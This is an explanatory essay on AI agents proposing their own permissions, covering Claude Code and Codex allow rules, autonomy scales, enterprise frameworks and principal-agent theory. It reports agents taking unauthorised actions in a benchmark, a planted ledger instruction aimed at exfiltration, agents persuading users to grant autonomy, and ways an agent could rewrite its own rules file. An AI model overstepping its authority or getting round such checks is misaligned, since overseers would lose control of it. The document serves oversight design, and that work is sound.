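# Systems that can recommend more authority for themselves but cannot grant it

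## Authority, autonomy and who may change them

Some automated systems can propose expanding their own permissions, but the change takes effect only if a person approves it. The most common current example is the coding agent, a program in which a language model writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. Engineers studied related arrangements in aircraft cockpits decades earlier.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows how this works. In its manual mode, it asks the user before running many kinds of command. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's automatic tests. The prompt shows the command with a short description and offers four answers. The user can say yes, say no, switch to a mode in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again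 for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so this last answer also covers the same command with anything added after it. Claude Code saves it as a rule in a settings file, and the rule normally applies to every later session in that code repository.

The agent always had the capability to run the tests, but it lacked the authority. Capability is what a system is able to do, with or without permission, and authority is what it has permission to do. Autonomy is how much it does without asking a person first. The new rule increases both the agent's authority and its autonomy, but a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. One example of high autonomy with little authority is the agent in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision.

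The offer of a rule is a proposal, which is a system's request for more authority for itself. The user is the confirmer, the person or body whose approval makes a proposal take effect. A plain "yes" gives a one-off approval, which permits a single action without changing future authority. "Don't ask again" makes a standing grant, which covers a class of future actions until it expires or somebody withdraws it. Claude Code's standing permission to edit files expires when the session ends, while the rule for `npm test` stays in the file. A stored grant that lets matching commands run without a prompt is an allow rule.

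The prompt shows "yes" and "don't ask again" side by side, and both are quick to choose. "Yes" requires the user to judge one command that is there to read, while "don't ask again" also requires judging commands that the agent has not yet written. Even a familiar command can do something different later, because `npm test` runs whatever test script the project's configuration file lists, and that file can change. Most research on permission prompts has measured one-off approvals, so applying its findings to standing grants requires further argument.

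### The pattern and its neighbours

Three conditions define the pattern:

1. The system may propose a change to its own authority.
2. The change has no effect until a person confirms it.
3. Something outside the system's control enforces this.

If a developer only instructs a language model to ask before it does anything risky, the limit depends on the model's own behaviour. The model would usually ask, but a mistake or malicious text in its input could lead it to act without asking. In Claude Code the permission rules are, in Anthropic's words, "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Written instructions affect what the model tries, but the ordinary program around it controls what runs. That program also drafts the offered rule from the command the model chose. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, the company's coding agent, Codex, can also suggest a rule when it asks to run a command outside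 its sandbox (a restricted environment that software outside the model enforces).

Many systems can only propose actions. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) discusses one example, the collision-avoidance system in airliners. When the system predicts a mid-air collision, it tells the pilots to take action, such as climbing, and they should begin within five seconds. They may ignore the advice if they are sure it is wrong, and the system cannot move the aircraft itself. Its authority stays the same however often pilots follow its advice.

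In other systems, authority can change, but only when a person starts the change. Pilots usually steer by hand during takeoff, often hand both lateral and vertical navigation to the automation in cruise, and may take one of them back for the landing. Coding agents can work this way too. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* lists rules that the company wrote in advance. One of them lets Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without approval. The company can set such a rule without a request from Codex.

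Some systems take over a task and report afterwards. Cockpit researchers call this kind of takeover "emergency logic", meaning that automation starts with no human initiation or intervention. Inagaki's example is the fully automated mode of Aegis, a naval combat system, which defends a ship without its operator because the operator may not have time to act. When the conditions for a takeover are narrow and easy to check, it seems right to say that the system's authority doesn't widen, since somebody wrote those conditions into it beforehand. This argument is less convincing when the system has to judge for itself whether the conditions hold, and people learn of the judgement from the report.

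Silence does not count as confirmation. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot of an approaching collision with the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond. There may be excellent reasons for this design, but a change that goes ahead unless somebody objects does not meet the requirement that a person confirm it.

### From levels of automation to levels of autonomy

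*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is the usual starting point for this subject. It reviewed how people and computers could share control of remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and it included a scale of ten levels of automation. Later writers mostly know the scale in a shortened form that Sheridan published in 1992. The scale is paraphrased below.

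| Level | What the computer does | Who decides on the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | The person |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The person |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The person |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The person |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The person |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer, unless the person objects |
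| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The computer |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it sees fit | The computer |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person | The computer |

Inagaki draws the important line between levels 5 and 6, because the person is assured of final authority only up to level 5.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an ordinary permission prompt is at level 5. An allow rule moves the matching commands to about level 7, where the agent runs them without asking and the user can see afterwards that it did. Choosing "don't ask again" is therefore a level-5 decision about the level of later commands. The scale can describe how commands are handled before and after that choice, but it has no entry for the choice itself because it ranks only decisions about actions.

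Critics have mostly objected to the scale on other grounds. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the single scale into four, one each for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a machine can rank high on one and low on another. A committee of the US National Research Council reasoned this way about air traffic control. It favoured heavy automation for gathering and analysing information but wanted human controllers to keep making most of the decisions. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that a single scale can represent only cases in which more automation means less human control, and proposes two separate dimensions. It also quotes Sheridan's own remark, from 2000, that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

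Research on adaptive automation came closer to addressing who changes the division of tasks between human and computer. The idea dates from 1974, when a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois was studying artificial intelligence for cockpits. The investigators found cases in which the pilot and computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. They concluded that tasks could pass back and forth between the two as conditions changed. Someone then has to decide when to hand a task over. Under "executive logic", the closest precedent for a coding agent's rule proposal, the computer does all the preparation for switching on the automation, but the human must approve the last step.

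William Rouse, who worked on adaptive automation from the 1970s, saw a problem with relying on people to decide when the automation should take over. A pilot needs help most when overloaded, but then has little attention left to instruct and monitor the aid. Rouse concluded that in some cases the machine would have to start the change. A simulation that Inagaki reports gives this some support. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) modelled the emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant, with the automation at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 had the shortest expected completion time and level 7 the lowest mental workload. Level 5, at which the automation waits for approval, was best on neither measure. However, the operators were modelled, and experiments with human subjects have had mixed results.

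How far Rouse's argument applies to coding agents is debatable. Few software projects need an answer within seconds, and an agent that waits for permission usually wastes only time. A cockpit handover is also temporary, since the pilot can take the task back later in the same flight, while an allow rule may stay in force long after the user has forgotten it. But the remark about attention seems to apply, because people use coding agents partly so they can do something else, and a permission prompt interrupts them.

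Recent work on AI agents has returned to levels of autonomy, now defined by the user's role. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and they distinguish five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate all five with the same agent, tools and request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises an article when asked. A collaborator edits a shared plan, divides up the work and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives preferences and feedback but may have no way to take direct control. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, for example because it lacks a password, or when an action is consequential enough to need approval. An observer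 can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

The model and its tools are the same throughout the example, which is a good reason to think that autonomy is a design choice and does not simply follow from capability. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the same separation in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework written at the oil company ExxonMobil, with one scale for what an agent can do and another for what the organisation allows. They compare the agent to an employee who can do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval.

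All of these schemes describe the levels in more detail than how a system moves between them. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body tests an agent and sets the highest level at which it may operate. If the agent's tools or surroundings change, the developer has to apply again. In the framework of Zheng and colleagues, reviewers first assess capability, which sets a ceiling, and then choose an allowed level according to whether the risk is acceptable. The organisation can later raise or lower the level. People start both procedures. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) comes closer to covering proposals from the agent itself, because it treats the choice of who decides, and when to revise that choice, as separate from the system's behaviour. An agent that proposes more authority for itself is trying to influence that choice.

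### Why let the system ask

One argument for letting a system request more authority is that its work reveals which permissions it needs. A coding agent that runs the tests after every edit meets the same permission prompt every time, and those prompts show exactly which permission is missing. Without proposals, the user would have to foresee the need and write the rule by hand, in a notation where one missing space changes which commands match. A rule drafted from an actual command can also start out narrow. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise rules, such as one for `cargo test` (Rust's test command), over a rule for everything that begins with `python`, and warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary" being guarded. A bad proposal does no harm by itself, because the agent's authority stays the same if the user refuses.

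All of that depends on the user being ready to refuse, but the features that make proposals useful also make refusal less likely. The system determines when the user is asked and how broad the suggested rule is, and it may also supply the reasons. The user is often busy, and the prompt will return after the next edit unless they accept the rule, so the most convenient answer is also the one that gives up the most control. They may drift into rubber-stamping, where their decision is a formality because they approve the rule without an examination that could have led them to refuse.

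Feng and colleagues list this among the open problems for agents whose users act as approvers. They also describe a more troubling version, in which an agent whose aims conflict with its user's exploits the user's inattention and gradually persuades them to give it more autonomy. They add that a safety test may rate an agent that can earn money entirely on its own as more dangerous than one that fails without a user's approval. If the user would approve with a simple click, the two agents carry much the same risk.

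## How working systems propose their own permissions

Codex and Claude Code, two coding agents that people use every day, already propose permission rules during ordinary work. Two less developed designs apply the same idea to a company's agents in general. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes a reference architecture for Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure and security company. Weber and Taneja's *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes a framework that their company, Pheo, has tried only in a small pilot.

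| Design | What starts a proposal | Evidence | Confirmer | What changes | How to undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | A command needs to leave the sandbox | The command and the model's reason for it | The user, by default | The user's rules file | Delete the rule |
| Claude Code's `/fewer-permission-prompts` | The user runs it | Past sessions | The user | The allow rules in a settings file | Remove rules in `/permissions` |
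| Cloudflare's Grant Review Loop | A pattern in the activity log | Denials, failed work, unused permissions | The policy owner | The template for future tasks | Change the template again |
| Digital Apprentice | A skill meets its promotion criteria | Correction rates and quality scores | An authorised person | The autonomy level of one skill | Automatic demotion |

### Codex: a rule suggested alongside a command

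By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox where they have no network access and can write only to the current workspace. If the model tries to install a software library, the command fails because the download needs the network. The model then resubmits the command and requests permission to run it outside the sandbox. It gives its reason as a short question, such as whether the user wants to download the project's dependencies. It may also suggest a prefix rule, which is a list of words. If the user accepts the rule, every command that begins with those words can run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

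The Codex source code contains OpenAI's instructions to the model about how broad a rule to request, which Hurd (2026) revised on 4 February in *fix(core) Request Rule guidance tweak*. They tell the model to pick a rule that will let it handle similar requests later without asking again. The rule should be "categorical and reasonably scoped to similar capabilities", and the model should rarely use the whole command as the rule. This is practical, since a rule that includes every file name in a command would hardly ever match again, but it also means that the standing permission offered to the user usually covers more than the command they are looking at.

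Before Hurd's revision, the model had to suggest a rule every time it resubmitted a blocked command. Hurd made the suggestion optional and told the model to avoid prefixes "that the user would be ill-advised to approve", such as `python3`. The instructions also forbid suggesting a rule for destructive commands such as `rm`, which deletes files.

Codex compares a command with a rule word by word, from the start. These examples show how much depends on the choice of words:

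| Accepted prefix | Runs without a prompt | Not covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `gh pr view` | `gh pr view 7888`, with or without further options | `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` |
| `cargo test` | `cargo test` with any options | `cargo install`, `cargo run` |
| `python` | Any Python script, and any Python code typed into the command itself | `python3 script.py`, `node script.js` |

The uncovered `gh` command views the same kind of page as the covered ones, but its words come in a different order, so the user gets an extra prompt. The `python` rule is too broad. Python carries out whatever instructions it receives, so the rule covers nearly anything that the user's own account could do. The `cargo test` rule is narrower because it specifies a job, but it has the same gap as the `npm test` rule, because the agent can edit the tests.

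OpenAI's Codex splits a simple chain of commands, checks each part against the rules and applies the strictest result. A rule that allows `git add` therefore doesn't approve a line that adds files and then deletes a folder. If the line uses more advanced features, such as variables, Codex compares the whole script with the rules as one command. A narrow rule normally won't match the whole script, so the user gets a prompt.

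OpenAI's developers originally had the program derive each proposed rule mechanically from the command. According to the change history of *codex-execpolicy*, the component that applies the rules, they began letting the model choose which rule to propose on 28 January 2026. Problems appeared within a month. Hurd (2026) wrote in *fix(core) Filter non-matching prefix rules* that GPT-5.3-Codex "really likes to write complicated shell scripts", and it was suggesting rules that would not have approved the command on the screen. A user could accept such a rule and get the same prompt again.

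Hurd's fix adds the model's suggested rule to a copy of the current rules and tests whether every part of the command would then run. If not, the software discards the suggestion and derives a rule itself. It also rejects some prefixes, including `python -c`, even if the model suggests them. In one test case, the command installs a package and then deletes a temporary folder, but the model suggests a rule only for the installation. Because that rule doesn't cover the deletion, the software instead proposes a rule for the deletion, which begins with `rm`. The instructions forbid the model from suggesting such a rule, but the software can still produce one, although it names a specific folder.

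When the user accepts a rule, Codex writes it to a file in the user's home directory and loads that file at each start, so the rule can apply across projects. The rule format has no field for an expiry date, so the grant lasts until somebody deletes it or adds a stricter rule. When several rules match a command, one that forbids it overrides one that requires a prompt, and both override one that allows it. Administrators can therefore set restrictions that a user's allow rules cannot override.

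### Claude Code: a list drafted from past sessions

When a user runs Claude Code's `/fewer-permission-prompts` command, the system reads past sessions and selects allow rules to propose. Unlike with an ordinary permission prompt, no task is waiting for an answer, so the user can refuse a rule without holding up work. But the user has to judge several classes of command in one sitting.

Past sessions show which permission prompts keep recurring, so they are better evidence than a single blocked command that a permission is needed. They are weaker evidence that the commands are safe, because the record of approvals is the same whether the user checked a command carefully each time or approved it without reading it.

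As in Codex, the breadth of each rule matters. Anthropic recommends putting the asterisk after the word that determines what the program does. `git log *` allows only commands that show a project's history, while `git *` allows every git command. Some programs exist to run other programs, so a rule such as `devbox run *` allows any command that comes after `run`.

Anthropic limits the rules that users can save from an ordinary prompt. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that the answer would allow. For a chain of commands, it saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five. Users can usually comment on a one-off approval or a refusal, but not on an answer that saves a rule, so they can't put a condition on a standing grant, such as "only until this bug is fixed".

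In Claude Code, a new allow rule cannot cancel an existing restriction, because the system checks rules that deny an action first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules. A user can therefore protect a firm limit from later proposals, including ones they accept carelessly.

Users can easily undo a grant. The `/permissions` command lists every rule with the file it came from, and removing a rule takes effect from the agent's next action, even in the middle of a task. But users have to remember to check the list. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026, 15 of which asked for approval while the agent worked. They concluded that "always allow" answers and session-wide permissions keep widening an agent's limits, with no principled mechanism for narrowing them.

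### Cloudflare: proposals that apply only to later tasks

Silverlock's model treats an agent as a single run of a single task. Someone defines a template for each kind of task, listing what the task may read, change and contact. When a run starts, the software gives it only the permissions that are in the template and that are also held by both the agent service and the person or system that requested the work. Permissions can be removed during the run, but nothing can extend them beyond this initial set.

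Silverlock's example is a nightly job that compares a payment company's report with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. Before the agent sees the report, the software removes the agent's access to the payment company and to an outside support desk, which leaves it fewer ways to leak what it has read.

The Grant Review Loop works on the templates between runs. If a permission has gone unused across many successful runs, the loop proposes removing it. It proposes a new permission when the same denial keeps recurring alongside failed work, provided the task's definition and the resource's owner both support the request. The evidence comes from the software that allows or blocks each action, so it doesn't depend on the model's account. A policy owner decides whether to accept each proposal.

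Silverlock requires much more than a count of denials because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. The count shows only how many times the agent tried something, and the agent or whoever is manipulating it controls that number. In the finance example, an attacker has planted text in a ledger entry telling the agent to send the account history to the support desk, and the software blocks the attempt. If the entry stayed there for a month, the log would show thirty identical denials, much like the log of a job that lacked a permission it needed.

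Checking whether any work failed helps to tell these apart, since the finance job can still post its summary without contacting the support desk. The resource owner can add information that the agent's behaviour doesn't show. Silverlock is also cautious about removing permissions, because one that looks unused may be needed for a rare recovery procedure.

The rule against adding permissions to a running task is inconvenient when an honest task turns out to need one more, because the task has to stop and somebody must authorise a new task. But the rule also prevents an agent that has already read sensitive data from obtaining a new way to send it out, however good its reasons sound.

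### The Digital Apprentice: promotion skill by skill

Weber and Taneja give each skill its own level of autonomy. At first the agent only observes people at work. At L0 it produces drafts, and a person reviews each one before it takes effect. At L1 its outputs are due to be used, but a person must approve them before they affect anything outside the system. At L2 it carries out the skill by itself while software monitors it, and a person intervenes only in exceptional cases. The same agent could be at L2 for booking meetings and at L0 for writing to clients.

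A person's authorisation after an observation period is enough for the agent to enter L0. Later promotions use a correction rate, ρ. The software groups a skill's outputs into consecutive windows of N outputs and calculates, for each window W:

ρ(W) = number of outputs that a person had to correct ÷ number of outputs in W

The skill moves from level Lᵢ to Lᵢ₊₁ if and only if it meets all of these conditions in the current window, Wₜ:

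- **Improvement:** ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋ₖ), where k = 3. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- **Few remaining corrections:** ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr.
- **Quality:** at least a proportion p of the outputs score τ or higher. This applies only if the organisation has a validated way to score quality.
- **Authorisation:** H_auth = 1, which records that a person explicitly approved the promotion.

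Weber and Taneja give a value only for k. They leave each organisation to set N, τ_corr, τ and p, and those choices largely decide how demanding promotion is. For example, if people corrected 10, 8, 5 and then 2 outputs in successive windows of 50, the correction rate would fall from 20% to 4%. The skill would then pass both tests on corrections with τ_corr at 5%, but not at 3%.

A skill that needed no corrections from the start can never pass the improvement test, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. A more worrying problem, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that a skill can pass without improving if its reviewer stops checking carefully, since the correction rate then falls too. They recommend monitoring the reviewers as well, with occasional planted checks.

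Demotion needs no approval. The software moves a skill down when its correction rate exceeds a threshold, ρ_demote, or when its inputs look so unfamiliar that uncertainty exceeds a limit, u_max. These thresholds have no numerical values either. To return to its old level, the skill must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. Making demotion easier than promotion seems right, since a mistaken demotion means some extra reviewing, while a mistaken promotion can let errors have real-world effects.

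The pilot doesn't show whether any of this works. It measured ways of improving the quality of answers, using 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and a second language model to score the answers. Weber and Taneja report no promotions or demotions.

### Enforcement outside the model

In all four designs, the agent cannot make the change it proposes, and the software around it has to enforce that limit. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers in Codex, a sandbox that limits what commands can do and an approval policy that determines when Codex must stop and ask. On the user's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox, so it blocks writes to a protected folder regardless of why the model attempted them.

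Silverlock wants enforcement both in the program that carries out the agent's tool calls and in the network, so that either should still hold if the other has a fault. Silverlock doesn't count instructions in the prompt as enforcement: "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Claude Code's permission rules match the text of a command, so Anthropic doesn't present them as a security boundary around a program and directs users who need one to the sandbox.

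In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models respect a limit that nothing enforces. The team, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. Each task came with a list of actions that the user had not authorised. In one, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but did not authorise it to post from their account. The test environment deliberately left the unauthorised actions possible, and a simulated user could answer the agent's questions.

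Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and program to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to violations more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the agent's materials (17.6%), so blocking attacks would leave much of the problem in place.

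The tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study come from known failures and include pressures that make overstepping more likely, so the study doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to exceed what the user authorised. The rate in everyday work is probably lower, although the study didn't count violations that weren't on its lists. But even 10.5% is far too high for a limit that is supposed to hold every time, so the result strongly supports enforcing limits outside the model.

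The study also gives some support to letting agents ask. Runs in which the agent consulted the user before finishing had a violation rate of 14.0%, compared with 21.6% for the others. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, program, reasoning effort and subject area. It may not be causal, since a generally cautious model might both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user was also set to refuse every unauthorised action an agent proposed, while a real person might approve one because they were tired or because the agent worded the request persuasively.

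External enforcement can only block what somebody has specified. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) looks at companies that run several agents on shared systems. Permissions there follow an agent's role and change slowly, while assignments can change every hour, so each agent holds much broader permissions than its current job requires. The paper argues that real systems cannot tailor permissions to each task, and that agents should keep to their assignments even when nothing forces them to.

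Silverlock's templates attempt what that paper describes as unachievable. They look feasible for a finance job that is the same every night. They are much harder to write in advance for a coding agent, whose next task could be almost anything, but this is also where letting the agent propose rules is most useful.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the ban on self-granting a formal basis. Let A be the ceiling that a person or organisation has declared, and let A_eff be the agent's authority at a given moment. The system must always maintain:

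A_eff ⪯ A

A_eff allows only requests that A also allows. Evidence about the agent and its surroundings can raise or lower A_eff within that limit. The agent must not be able to escalate its own authority, so no part of the system that it controls, including the part that makes proposals, may by itself rewrite the policy, the decisions about evidence or the record of the agent's authority.

The condition matters most for agents that learn, which may become more capable by improving their own prompts, skills or memory. Shajari treats such a change as a possible reason to reassess an agent's authority, but never as a source of authority in itself.

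Shajari also addresses actions that are already queued when a grant is undone. The system gives each state of the agent's authority a version number. If an agent queues a trade under version 41 and its trading limit then falls, the current version becomes 42, and the software rejects the trade when it comes up for execution. Shajari's prototype did this in a simulated trading system. The tests did not include an agent trying to gain authority through learning, so that part of the condition is stated but untested.

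### What developers tell models about seeking authority

Instructions cannot enforce a limit, but they affect which proposals reach the user. As of late 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, told models not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power, credentials and other resources. It also told them to act autonomously for a user only within a scope that both the user and the model understood. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways and to raise disagreements through legitimate channels. It also says that Anthropic aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases.

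Suggesting a permission rule is compatible with both documents, as long as the user remains free to refuse. The Codex instructions tell the model to choose rules that will save it from asking again, so a broad request from Codex is poor evidence that the model wants power. Good motives are also not enough to keep an agent's authority small, because a well-behaved model could build up a great deal of it through requests that each seemed reasonable.

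### Three hard cases

An agent that treats silence as consent might announce that it will gain a permission in ten minutes unless the user objects. If the user says nothing, nobody has confirmed the change, as with the combat aircraft that takes control when its pilot doesn't respond. Agreeing to the ten-minute rule beforehand doesn't help much, because the user would be accepting whatever the agent later announces, except what they notice and object to in time. In Codex, by contrast, users can have a second model review requests in their place, and the action does not run if that review times out. Silence is much less of a problem when it removes authority, as when a temporary grant expires.

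**Promotion follows automatically from criteria that a person approved earlier.** In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), the user sets a ceiling on the agent's authority that only a new grant from the user can raise. Below the ceiling, evidence about the agent's competence or record can move its authority up and down. This suggests that with automatic promotion, the person made the whole grant when they set the ceiling, and each promotion releases another part of it. The system hasn't granted itself anything, but these promotions aren't proposals either, because nobody confirms them. The Digital Apprentice stays within the definition by requiring a new authorisation for each promotion.

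An agent that can manufacture the evidence for its own promotion may get past the criteria, so the paper treats the ceiling as the security boundary. It treats the criteria as a way to avoid giving an honest agent work it would do badly. Honest agents can also get stuck, since an agent that isn't allowed to run tests cannot build up a record of passing them. A sensible test for a ceiling is whether the person setting it would accept the agent operating at that level on its first day.

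**The system can edit the file that stores its rules.** Claude Code saves rules in a `.claude` folder inside the repository, and Codex can load project rules from a `.codex` folder. These folders are in the same area as the files the agent edits. If the agent could change them freely, the limits on its authority would depend on its good behaviour, and the system would not meet the definition.

In the default sandbox of OpenAI's Codex, an existing `.codex` folder is read-only, although the agent can write to the folder that contains it. Anthropic treats `.claude` as a protected path, but the protection depends on the permission mode. One mode lets the agent write to `.claude` without a prompt, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent cannot cause damage. Codex also has a setting that turns off both the sandbox and approvals.

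An allow rule can also undermine the protection. Programs that run outside the sandbox may have the same file access as the user, which includes the rules file. A rule for `python` could therefore let code that the agent wrote change the rules. The narrower rule for `cargo test` could do the same, since the agent can edit the tests. A rule for `gh pr view`, which only displays a proposed code change, should not cause this problem. Whether Codex meets the definition may therefore depend on which rules its user has already accepted or written.

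## Formal authority and real authority

Enforcement outside the model guarantees that an agent's authority stays the same until a person confirms a change, but not that the person considered the change before confirming it. If a user accepts every suggested rule without reading it, the agent is effectively choosing its own permissions, even though the user has the same rights as someone who studies each rule. Economists and political scientists studied this problem long before coding agents existed, mostly in companies and public budgets.

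### Why organisations separate proposing from approving

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps. Initiation produces proposals, ratification selects which ones go ahead, implementation carries them out, and monitoring measures and rewards the performance of the people responsible. The paper calls initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control".

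Fama and Jensen are concerned with managers who don't bear the financial consequences of their decisions. If a salaried manager starts a bad project, most of the loss falls on the shareholders. They argue that organisations run by such managers survive by giving management and control of the same decision to different people. Large companies, big professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits all have some kind of board that ratifies major decisions and can dismiss the top managers. Auditors apply the same idea at lower levels of an organisation when they recommend that whoever sends out the bills not also receive or record the payments.

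Many small businesses do not separate managing a decision from controlling it. If one person has nearly all the relevant knowledge, a separate approver would add delay and little else. It is efficient for that person to do both, as long as they also own the business and bear its losses. A programmer who writes a script and runs it on their own computer is in roughly this position. Once the programmer hands the job to a coding agent, the agent has much of the detailed knowledge, but the programmer still bears the loss if it deletes the wrong folder.

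So the case for a separate confirmer seems even stronger for coding agents than for managers, who at least risk their jobs. But a standing grant, such as an allow rule, changes how the four steps work. With one-off approvals, the agent initiates and implements each command and the user ratifies it. With an allow rule, the user ratifies a whole class of commands in advance. Monitoring is then the user's main control over those commands, but users often accept such rules so that they can stop monitoring.

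Ratifying in advance can still be sensible. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) observe that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every individual action, and they propose "delegation envelopes" that would do this for AI agents. In their example, a travel agent program may make a domestic rebooking without approval only if the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. The proposal is conceptual, and they haven't tested it. But it illustrates a weakness of allow rules, because a rule for `npm test` limits only how the command begins, whereas the travel rule limits what an action may cost.

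Fama and Jensen found that separating the proposal of decisions from their ratification is common among organisations that have survived. This is a reason to have a ratifier, but it doesn't measure how well ratifiers examine proposals. They accept that a board fails as a control unless it limits top managers' discretion, and that those managers are often its most influential members and nominate the outside directors. Part of their answer is that boards also hear from lower-level managers about the people above them. A user who hears a rule explained only by the agent doesn't have a second source like this.

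### When the better-informed party decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers a theory of how much a ratifier will examine. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. The principal has formal authority, and the agent works for the principal. For coding agents, the principal is the user who acts as confirmer, and the agent is the software.

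The principal and the agent face several projects that look alike at first. Some would be very bad, so an uninformed principal would not pick one at random. The agent studies the projects and, with probability e, learns what each is worth. The principal can also investigate, and becomes informed with probability E. An informed principal chooses the project that is best for her, which is worth B. If only the agent is informed, it recommends the project it likes best.

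That project is worth αB to the principal on average, where α, the congruence of their interests, is above 0 and at most 1. In the simplest version, α is the probability that the same project is best for both of them, and the agent's choice is worth nothing to the principal when they differ. An uninformed principal therefore does better by accepting the recommendation than by refusing it. Her expected payoff is:

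U = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − cost of checking

Raising E slightly gains her B in place of the αeB that she could expect without checking. She should keep raising it until that gain equals the marginal cost of checking:

(1 − αe)·B = marginal cost of checking

Aghion and Tirole leave the cost function general. A convenient choice is B·E²/2, which has a marginal cost of B·E. Cancelling B gives:

E = 1 − αe

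The agent has real authority when it is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. Two cases show how quickly control can shift:

| Outcome | α = e = 0.5 | α = e = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The principal is informed and decides | 75% | 19% |
| The agent effectively decides | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Neither is informed and nothing happens | 12.5% | 8.1% |

The principal rationally checks the better agent much less. If she kept E at 0.75 with this agent, her payoff after subtracting the effort of checking would be about 0.67B. Cutting E to 0.19 raises it to about 0.83B. A principal who approves most proposals unread may therefore be using her time well.

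However, the principal's total exposure to unwanted choices doesn't fall. In the simplest version of the model, when α and e are both 0.5, 6.25% of all cases end with the agent getting through a project that the principal would not have chosen. When both are 0.9, the share is about 7.3%. The better agent proposes such projects less often, but the principal catches a far smaller share of them.

She also has to be right about α, which Aghion and Tirole treat as fixed and known. Suppose she believes α is 0.9 and sets E at 0.19, but α is really 0.5. With e still at 0.9, unwanted projects go through in about 36% of cases. Checking is one of the main ways she could discover her mistake, and she has nearly stopped checking. This seems to me the most worrying implication for AI agents, because a user's estimate of an agent's alignment rests largely on its past behaviour.

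Permission requests also break the assumption that a recommended project is never worse on average than doing nothing, because a bad allow rule can cause harm. Suppose a conflicting proposal causes the principal a loss of L instead of giving her nothing. Approving without checking is then worthwhile only if αB is at least (1 − α)L. If α is 0.9, L can be at most nine times B. The benefit of avoiding some prompts is small compared with the harm of losing a database, so a rational user should refuse many broad rules they haven't examined.

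Aghion and Tirole consider a harmful project in a footnote. If the agent has hard information, which the principal can verify without effort or expense, the principal can refuse to approve any proposal until the agent shows that it isn't the harmful one. A coding agent that proposes a permission rule can meet this demand only in part, because the rule also covers commands the agent hasn't written yet.

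The timing also differs, because both parties investigate at once in the main version of the model, whereas a user usually starts checking when a prompt appears. Aghion and Tirole also describe this sequential case, in which the principal's checking no longer depends on e. With the same cost function, E = 1 − α, so she checks half of the proposals when α is 0.5 and a tenth when it is 0.9. The user then has reason to check less if the agent is better aligned, but not if it is better at finding useful rules.

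A principal has less real authority when she supervises more agents. If she has m identical agents, the burden of checking depends on how much she does across all of them, and the probability that she is informed about any one agent's choice becomes E = (1 − αe)/m. With α and e at 0.5, a principal with one agent is informed 75% of the time. With four agents, this falls to about 19% for each, and each agent effectively decides about 41% of the time, up from 12.5%. Someone who runs four coding agents in parallel may lose real authority in much the same way.

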